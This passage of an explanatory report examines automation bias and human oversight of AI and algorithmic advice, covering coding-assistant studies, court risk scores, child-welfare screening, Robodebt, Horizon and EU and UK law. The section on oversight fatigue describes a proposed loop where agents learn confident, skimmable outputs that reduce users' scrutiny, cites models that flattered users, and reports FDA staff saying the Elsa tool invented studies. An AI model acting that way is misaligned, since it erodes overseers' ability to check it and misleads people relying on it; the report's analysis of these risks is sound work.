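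Developers with the assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for those without it. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The developers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, and Anthropic attributes their stronger debugging to that practice. Debugging is also the skill a person most needs to catch an AI's mistakes.

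The developers used the assistant in different ways. Four who let it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who kept asking it to find and fix their errors, averaged 24% and were also slower. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the keener ones may have asked better questions. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would remember a year later.

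Participants also chose whether to use AI in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles in three phases, with AI help available only in the second. In the last phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, about 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by people who hadn't. People who found the puzzles hard were probably more likely to ask, so the AI may not have caused this difference. There is stronger evidence that people did worse alone afterwards than their speed with AI suggested. A manager who judged a new official by the quality of assisted decisions could likewise overestimate how well the official would decide alone.

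Evidence of this kind doesn't support a general claim that AI is making people less skilled, or a confident claim that it isn't. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that the studies that can identify an effect are small and tied to one setting, while the large datasets on AI use don't record what people can do without it.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

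*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising an automated system tires people and weakens the abilities they need to supervise it. The paper adds that AI systems can learn from the people who supervise them, unlike the automation in Bainbridge's factories.

In one proposed feedback loop, a person who approves an agent's actions all day gets tired, loses track of what the agent is doing and slowly loses the skill to judge it, so they approve more quickly and on weaker grounds. The developer treats those approvals as a sign of success and trains the next version to get more of them. That version learns to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, so its users scrutinise it even less. This could happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards approval after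 people have stopped checking what they approve.

There is good evidence that people who supervise machines stop paying attention, from the flight simulations of the 1990s to the permission requests in Claude Code. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on experienced developers who relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Both shortcuts save time and often give the right answer.

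There is weaker evidence that supervising a machine makes people lose skill. The colonoscopy study measured how well doctors did the task themselves, and the coding trial measured what people learned. Neither tested how many of a machine's errors people could catch after months of supervising it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but this may well be because the model was doing much of the writing, and it doesn't show that they could no longer write.

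Fatigue and loss of skill both weaken checking, but at very different speeds. A supervisor worn out by the fiftieth request may be sharp again the next morning, while one who has forgotten the income rules, or never learned them, will be no better after a rest. An office could therefore solve the fatigue with shorter shifts and still have supervisors who lack the skill to check.

The claim that careless approvals lead to worse machines is the most original part of the argument and has the least evidence. Developers do train language models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, so approval is clearly not always a sign of quality. But they don't show that approvals from tired people have made any agent's plans easier to skim, and they call the loop "potential". Developers also increasingly use AI models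 instead of people to rate a system's answers, which would weaken this loop but also give people less influence over what the system learns.

People learned how far to trust search engines, but they may not adapt as well to agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine gives people pages to judge, while an agent takes actions and asks people to authorise them at a pace they can't easily follow. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. A simpler reason for doubt is that people adapt by finding out when they were wrong, and someone who approves an agent's work without checking it finds out only when something visibly breaks. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they got immediate feedback and payment for accuracy.

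The loop could also end if a developer learns that people approve nearly everything and stops asking them. Anthropic did much the same in August 2026, when it made its automated check the default for most individual users and small teams, though it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. When people aren't asked, they can't approve carelessly because they're tired, but they also lose most of their chances to refuse.

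## Machine advice in regulation, courts and public agencies

A developer who approves a dangerous command usually puts their own project at risk, but when a benefits official approves a mistaken refusal, the claimant bears the loss and has no other office to apply to. Judges, child-protection workers and regulators have similar power over other people. They usually have to give reasons for their decisions, and many have far more cases than they can study closely.

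*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, which use scores that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The judges, who faced heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, cited the scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who quotes a score after deciding on strict conditions isn't deferring to it, but the court record may look the same as if the judge had.

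Officials also have to think about blame. If a judge releases a defendant with a high score who then commits a violent crime, newspapers can report that the judge ignored a warning. If the judge jails the defendant instead, nobody will learn whether release would have been safe. This gives judges more reason to follow high scores than low ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes this missing information as a problem for researchers, who can observe new crimes only among the people judges release.

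### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran experiments in the Netherlands to look for automation bias and selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned.

In the first experiment, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. However, this test can't show whether people follow both kinds of advice too readily.

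A second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert, so the algorithm neither created nor removed the bias.

These participants were members of the public. When the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. A national scandal over childcare benefits had recently exposed discrimination by the Dutch tax authority, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert. That is plausible, but civil servants may also have differed from the public before the scandal.

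Selective adherence can make a fair tool produce unfair results. Suppose the benefits software wrongly refuses 50 claims from immigrants and 50 from other people. If officials look hard at refusals that surprise them, they might catch 30 of the errors against other people but only 10 of those against immigrants. Twice as many immigrants as other people would lose money they were owed (40 against 20), but an audit of the software alone would show the same number of errors for both groups.

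Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found a related pattern with pretrial risk scores. They asked 554 people online, none of them recruited as judges, to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released. Each person read 25 profiles based on real cases, which included the defendant's race. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score, which did not use race. For each defendant, the researchers compared the average estimates of the two groups:

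influence = (average with score − average without score) / (score − average without score)

This measure of influence works much like the weight of advice, but people don't have to commit to an answer before seeing the risk score. The average influence was 0.61, so people gave the score more weight than their own judgement. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, it influenced them about equally for black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 25.9% stronger for black defendants (0.68) than for white ones (0.54).

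If the score was ten percentage points above their unaided estimate, people would raise that estimate by 6.8 points for a black defendant and 5.4 for a white one. The average increases in the experiment were 7.5 and 6.3 points. Chance could explain that difference (p = 0.076), although another analysis of the same data found a clearer difference. The bias seems real but modest in any single case.

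The score still made people more accurate. Their false positive rate, the share of harmless defendants they rated as likely to offend or miss court, fell from 17.7% to 14.8%. The tool alone would have had a rate of 10.1%. People's opinions of the tool's accuracy had no clear relation to how accurate it was on the cases they saw, and people who were more confident in their own predictions did worse. But they could tell roughly how much the score had influenced them, which the analysts working with a hidden lean mostly could not. The advice here was a number on the screen, which is easier to notice than an argument.

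### What an AI label changed for teachers

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a wrong recommended mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. A list stated which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The recommended mark was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for others, which had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers also randomly attributed the 5 to either a human colleague or an AI system.

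| Recommended mark | Fair mark | Average error, "colleague" label | Average error, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the recommended mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the teachers' error by 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between teachers. The label made no clear difference when the recommended mark was too lenient. The teachers therefore deferred more to AI only when it was too harsh, and in those cases the label would lower a student's mark by about a third of a point on average.

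Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* says teachers were less likely to correct the AI. But the main measure was how far their marks were from the fair one, not how many teachers changed the 5, so the effect could also come from teachers who changed it by too little. The headline finding also leaves out a larger problem shown in the table, that teachers made big errors under both labels even with a list of which answers were right. They did worst when correcting the mark meant lowering it.

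The reason for the label's effect is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute it mainly to teachers seeing a strict AI as competent, but that is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader, whether its mark was harsh or lenient. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice. On average they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students at all, another sign that distrust doesn't guarantee careful checking.

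The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School emphasizes these differences, but the uncertainty ranges overlap for some of the comparisons. It is reasonable to conclude that confidence with technology didn't protect teachers from the error, but the evidence that it made them more prone to it is weaker.

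People sometimes favour the more lenient advice. In a study of cases in Maryland where officials had miscalculated the recommended sentence, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were too low for violent offences, and tended to discount ones that were too high.

### Screeners who caught wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which cites that study, examined how officials handled faulty scores in real cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of a child having to leave home was high enough, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval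 to leave it uninvestigated.

A technical fault then made some scores wrong, partly because the system recorded zeros for information it should have retrieved. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared the screeners' decisions with both the original and recalculated scores.

The screeners clearly used the tool. Before the mandatory label existed, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for it, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such calls. But they also overrode the tool, and did so more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all calls that carried the label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the wrong labels and fewer than 34% of the right ones, even though each override required a supervisor.

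They did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. These seem to have been good decisions, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the visited families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other visited families in that range.

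These results are some of the best evidence that a human in the loop can work, but they don't prove that screeners were right each time they overrode the tool. A "wrong" score was one that differed from what the software should have calculated, and even a correctly calculated score could misjudge a family. Many of the errors were small. Screeners could also have had good reasons to investigate a call with a wrong score, since the score was only one thing they had to consider.

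De-Arteaga and colleagues think two features of the job helped. Screeners heard the details of the call and could look up the original records, so they often had correct information when the tool did not. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived. A benefits official who can check the payslips and has assessed claims by hand is in a similar position. Nobody knows whether screeners hired later, who have always worked with the tool's scores, would do as well.

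The screeners corrected many individual scores, apparently without realising that the software had a fault. A screener who rejects a score because it doesn't fit the family has no particular reason to suspect that the same fault has made hundreds of other scores wrong.

### Judges who went their own way

Judges have often ignored risk scores. Kentucky required courts to use them in pretrial decisions from 2011, and the law professor Megan Stevenson studied the effects. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, but that more than half of this increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson said judges were "going back to their prior ways". According to Green and Chen, the tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate reached only about 35% before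 falling again.

Judges in Virginia also relied less on risk scores over time. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient with young defendants whom the tool rated as high risk. A judge might reasonably think that a 19-year-old is both more likely to offend again and less to blame. The tool measures only the likelihood of reoffending, so a judge who departs from it may still agree with the score.

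The drop in reliance is the opposite of what research on complacency would predict. One explanation is that judges had firm habits before the scores were introduced and little reason to give up those habits once the novelty wore off. Judges also have to defend their decisions in public, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability to others reduced automation bias. They suggest that this matters for elected judges.

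The strongest test so far is the first randomised field trial of a pretrial tool, which covered 1,891 cases. *Man and machine* reports that judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without the tool. The 70% figure is therefore a poor measure of deference, since judges would probably have made most of the same decisions without the tool.

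*Man and machine* concludes that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on machine advice. That seems right for the tools in these studies, most of them simple scores used in American courts. It would be a mistake to extend this conclusion to a system that drafts a judge's reasons in fluent prose, because a judge who is given a score still has to write the reasons.

Independence doesn't guarantee good decisions, though. In research by Kleinberg and colleagues described in the review, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they were too lenient with high-risk people accused of minor offenses. In a simulation, researchers estimated that an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people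 without increasing crime. These estimates don't come from a court that used the algorithm.

A study of 62 judges found that some did better than the algorithm by overriding it. These judges considered aggravating circumstances and violent charges, which helped them predict misconduct. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of misconduct. A court that wants good overrides therefore needs to know which judges make them and why.

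Some overrides also appear to treat groups unequally. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's study of Kentucky, in which judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. In Virginia, when judges departed from the tool's advice, black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. These findings are closer to selective adherence by real officials than anything in the Dutch experiment, although the judges may have had information that the researchers did not.

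### Three public failures

Deference by the person handling the case was only part of the problem in the best-known government computer disasters, which often come up in discussions of over-reliance. In some of them, people had almost no role in handling individual cases, and in all of them institutions rejected evidence that something was wrong.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to recover overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight they claimed.

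Robodebt's main change for staff was to remove most of them from the decision. Officers had previously investigated mismatches themselves, for instance by contacting an employer. Under the scheme, the person who received the letter had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Training in how to question a computer would not have helped officers who never saw the file.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to its report, government lawyers warned in 2014 that income averaging might not be lawful, and a tribunal later ruled against it in individual cases. But the department neither challenged those rulings in a higher court nor stopped using the method. By the time the government conceded in court in 2019, the scheme had raised unlawful debts against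 more than 400,000 people.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to choose which applications officials should examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that non-Dutch nationality could raise an application's risk score, and that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation for the scores. These officials had the right to disagree with the model but lacked the information to judge whether a high score was justified. That made deference likely, though it is hard to say how often it happened.

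Much of the harm came from human decisions. The tax authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, such as failing to prove that they had paid their share of the cost, and many owed tens of thousands of euros. In its report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, parliament, officials and the courts. Judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, while parents struggled to get answers or see their files. A perfectly fair risk model would have selected different families for checks, but the authority would still have ruined those who had made small mistakes.

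The British Post Office's Horizon system, introduced in 1999, was accounting software that recorded how much money each branch should have. It did not give advice. When a branch had less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office held the branch's manager, called a subpostmaster, responsible for the shortfall. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. In 2019 the High Court ruled that errors in the software could cause such shortfalls and had done so many times.

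People took part in every stage of these cases. Investigators, prosecutors, judges and juries all accepted Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing. This deference was probably reasonable for many of them, because they could not test the software and the Post Office assured them it was reliable.

The Post Office had much less excuse. Subpostmasters called its helpline to report unexplained shortfalls, and it told many of them that nobody else had the problem. In the first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, but the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Employees who knew about the errors were protecting the system, or their employer, from people who had correctly doubted it, rather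 than showing automation bias.

Requiring a person to approve every decision could have stopped many Robodebt letters. It would have done little for the Dutch parents, whose files officials already reviewed, or for the subpostmasters, since people already decided whether to pursue and prosecute them. Those two groups needed someone outside the organisation pursuing them to examine the underlying records and take their complaints seriously.

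### Regulators that use language models

Regulators now use language models in their own work. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can go on sale, introduced a tool called Elsa for all its staff. The agency said that Elsa could help employees read, write and summarise, and that they were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and identify inspection priorities. In December 2025 the FDA added AI agents that can carry out multi-step tasks. It said that staff could choose whether to use them and that the system's rules included human oversight.

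CNN reported in July 2025 that, according to FDA employees, the agency's AI tool Elsa sometimes invented studies or misrepresented real ones. The agency's leaders replied that staff did not have to use it. The complaints are somewhat reassuring because they show that some employees were checking. But an invented study is fairly easy to find, because a search for it turns up nothing. To notice that a summary leaves out a side effect, a reviewer has to read the original documents, which uses up much of the time the summary saved.

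In its announcements, the FDA doesn't say how often reviewers correct Elsa or which errors they miss. Without such figures, "human oversight" could mean that a scientist rereads the trial data or only skims a summary.

In May 2025 the British government published a more useful comparison, from the first live use of Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to government proposals into themes. Consult processed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and officials checked its results against their own. The government reported that the differences had little effect on the ranking of themes. This is decent evidence that the tool can count common opinions, but weaker evidence that it will spot a danger that only one respondent, such as a nurse, mentions, and that response may matter more to a regulator than the ranking does.

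Some US officials have used AI to decide which rules to remove. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, a body set up to cut federal spending and regulation, had built a tool to find rules that the law did not require. The body planned to review about 200,000 rules and eliminate half of them. Staff at the housing department had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of regulation. Agency employees were supposed to review its suggestions, but one told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law in several places.

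In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft new regulations with Google's Gemini. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80–90% of the writing, and the department's top lawyer said that rules didn't need to be perfect, only "good enough". Staff would still revise the drafts, and other officials and the public can object before most rules take effect, so there are more checks on these drafts than on decisions about benefits claims.

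However, a mistake in a rule affects everyone the rule covers, and many of the choices in a safety regulation have no single right answer. If a model's draft requires inspections every two years, two years becomes the starting point, even if an engineer working without the draft would have chosen one year. The agency must also publish its reasons, which courts rely on when they review a rule. If the same model drafts those reasons, they could read well even if no one at the agency weighed one year against two.

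## What the law asks of the person who decides

Agencies that use machine advice usually promise that a person will make the final decision. Courts and regulators then have to work out whether that person really makes the decision or only signs off on the machine's advice. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, restricts decisions that machines make alone. Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that people are supposed to oversee.

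### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

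The word "solely" leaves a loophole. A bank could let software refuse loans, pay a clerk to click "confirm" and argue that a human made every decision. A version of this argument came before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but it would not reveal the factors it used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

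The CJEU applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The CJEU held that calculating a score can be a decision, and software calculated this one, so the first two conditions were met. The third depended on how banks used the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore played "a determining role", so producing it was itself an automated decision.

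Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, applicants would have nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA could reply that it didn't decide anything, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

### A clerk who nearly always follows the score

Suppose a bank clerk reviews 200 loan applications with scores below the bank's threshold and refuses 196 of them, or 98%. That is "almost all cases", so the credit agency has probably made 196 automated decisions and needs one of the three exceptions, even though the clerk had the right to approve any of the loans.

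The answer is less clear if the clerk read every file. If the clerk would have refused 190 of the 196 applicants without the score, because they had missed payments on other loans, then the score changed six decisions, which is hard to call a determining role. If the clerk would otherwise have refused only 60, the score changed 136. The refusal rate is 98% in both cases, so a court would need other evidence to tell them apart.

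The CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of that factual finding. A court with different evidence about banks could reach the opposite result. The CJEU also set no percentage, so it is unclear whether a clerk who follows low scores 70% of the time draws on them "strongly" enough.

The benefits office differs from the SCHUFA case because it both runs the software and makes the decision, with no outside agency involved. But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment broadly. On their account, a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on the machine's output, even when the responsible person has the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. An office whose officials approve refusals without reading them would then need a law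 that authorises automated decisions and protects claimants.

This test comes close to identifying who has real authority, since it depends on the effect of the machine's output rather than on whose name is in the file. Its remedy is weaker, because a claimant who wins the right to human intervention gets a second official, who may look at the same recommendation and approve it just as quickly.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

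The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, *Automated decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK's new automated decision-making rules*, anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, as in credit scoring.

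The new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a guide for businesses, explains that organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond to and challenge those decisions, and give them access to human intervention.

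If a court finds that a bank clerk's involvement in a decision wasn't meaningful, the decision is unlawful in the EU unless an exception applies. In the UK it is generally lawful as long as the bank provides the required safeguards, so a British bank has less to lose from such a finding.

The clerk's own involvement matters more directly under the British test. A clerk who spends ten minutes on each file and can explain each refusal has a good case for meaningful involvement, even with a 98% refusal rate, while one who spends four seconds has a very poor case. Most real clerks fall in between, and the word "meaningful" doesn't determine whether they pass. On 31 March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator began consulting on guidance. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, advises that human review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent" and more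 than a token gesture.

### What overseers must be able to do under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean in the benefits office |
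|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Knowing that the software handles irregular incomes badly |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Remembering that months of good recommendations make checking feel pointless |
| Interpret its output correctly | Knowing whether "high risk of overpayment" means 5% or 50% |
| Decide not to use it, or override its output | Paying a claim that the software recommended refusing |
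| Intervene in its operation or stop it | Halting a batch of refusal letters after finding a fault |

The second row contains the clause on automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. Laux and Ruschemeier believe no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias, and they found little in the Act's history to explain why lawmakers chose only this one.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

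Article 14 covers an official's right to reject a recommendation, much of the information needed for final control and some of the skill. It doesn't mention enough time to read a file or the willingness to disagree, which final control also requires. Article 26 helps a little by requiring deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

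The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

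Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, so a benefits office that installs its software today could have more than three and a half years before Article 14 protects its claimants. The Act may not cover very simple software at all. Laux and Ruschemeier think even SCHUFA's scoring system is probably not "AI" as the Act defines it.

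### Awareness without a measured effect

Suppose the provider of the benefits software adds a warning above each recommendation that people tend to over-rely on automated advice. Officials read it once and keep accepting 80% of the wrong recommendations. The provider could argue that it has enabled the officials to remain aware of automation bias, and the clause doesn't expressly require anyone to measure whether they make fewer mistakes.

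Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify. They also point out that it wrongly places the duty on providers alone. Providers control the screen and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, training and how accountable people are for results, which the office controls. Article 26 doesn't mention the bias, although they argue that courts should read a similar duty into it.

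Some evidence suggests that awareness alone does little. In Skitka's flight simulations, explaining the typical errors to students in advance reduced one kind of error but not the other.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee a system "effectively", so measures against automation bias have to work. That seems the better reading, since a warning that changes nothing doesn't make oversight effective. But this requirement would be hard to enforce. One wrongly approved refusal doesn't show automation bias, because a careful official can also make a mistake. A claimant's lawyer would need to show a pattern across many decisions, and would probably need an expert to interpret it. Time stamps could help. An official who approved 200 refusals in ten minutes spent an average of three seconds on each, which is too short to read a set of payslips.

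Many decisions also have no agreed right answer to compare with the official's. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's, but the person overseeing the software may still reasonably judge the selection fair. An expert would struggle to say whether that person deferred to the machine or disagreed with the provider's measure.

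They suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI and could include a checklist of causes and remedies. Testing each oversight arrangement would be better, but they doubt that lawmakers would accept the cost. They also worry that constant warnings could lead officials to reject good advice.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act left Article 14 unchanged but weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to "take measures to support" that understanding but do not have to guarantee any particular level, which moves the law slightly further from requiring results.

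Complying with Article 14 also doesn't settle whether a decision is automated under Article 22. An office could train its officials, warn them about automation bias and give them an override button, and still let the software's output determine the result of nearly every claim.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's conditions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, gives more practical advice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The document sets out four conditions for effective oversight but doesn't interpret the law. Three of the conditions come almost unchanged from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*: the means to intervene, enough information and fitting intentions. The fourth is agency, which replaces self-control and means that people can actually override the system when appropriate.

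That change puts more emphasis on the employer, because a person with perfect self-control may still fear the consequences of disagreeing. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different levels of help. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

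A person can lack fitting intentions without deferring to the machine. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more inclined to follow an AI's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first. A bank clerk with those priorities might often override the software and still treat applicants unfairly.

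The EDPS also recommends that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decisions are automated and plan its oversight accordingly. This is a sensible default, since the organisation can find out how its officials behave far more easily than a claimant can. The EDPS also calls for regular outside audits. One audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this figure as a reason to ask whether officers judge cases for themselves, and an agreement rate can't support a much stronger conclusion.

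### Legitimising bad systems and blaming the nearest person

A more basic objection is that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Ben Green, who ran the experiment on pretrial risk scores with Chen, examined 41 such requirements in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that research shows they mostly can't do this reliably. The promise of oversight then makes flawed or controversial systems look acceptable and lets the agencies and companies responsible for them shift blame to the staff who use them.

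The claim about people's abilities is a little too sweeping, since child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's mistakes. But they missed many others, so an agency that relied on them to catch every error would have been badly wrong.

The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments and sometimes suggested unsafe ones. Its providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it confidently.

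When a system fails, the nearest human can end up bearing the responsibility even though they barely controlled it, which protects the system and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits this description. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed a pedestrian, and its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Accident investigators criticised both the driver and Uber, which had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was clearly at fault, so she didn't simply take the blame for a machine. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car she seldom had to correct, and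 decades of research had shown that people do that job badly.

A warning about automation bias could have a similar effect in the benefits office. After a claim is wrongly refused, the provider can show that it warned the official, and the manager can show that the official had the right to reject the system's recommendation. Neither has to explain why the official had 40 seconds per file. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the most critical danger of badly designed oversight is the illusion of control it creates by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

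### What a named person still provides

An official who defers to the software is still useful, because the claimant has a person to write to and a tribunal has someone to question. The official's signature also makes it harder for the office to blame a supplier. In OQ's case, SCHUFA said the lenders were responsible, but lenders generally couldn't explain its scores. A rule that makes somebody answer for each decision at least prevents that. A claimant facing eviction may also care more about a quick appeal than about how closely the first official read the file.

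This reply works best for appeals and liability. It is much weaker for the duty to give reasons, because an official who never understood a recommendation can't explain it, and may invent a justification that sounds better than the real one. A tribunal would then review reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal.

The official also doesn't have to be the one who is liable. The GDPR places its main duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which here means the office. A named official can handle the claimant's questions while the office pays for the mistakes. This keeps most of the benefits of a named person and avoids much of the unfairness Elish describes, though a manager can still discipline the official and a newspaper can still print their name.

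### Proof before use

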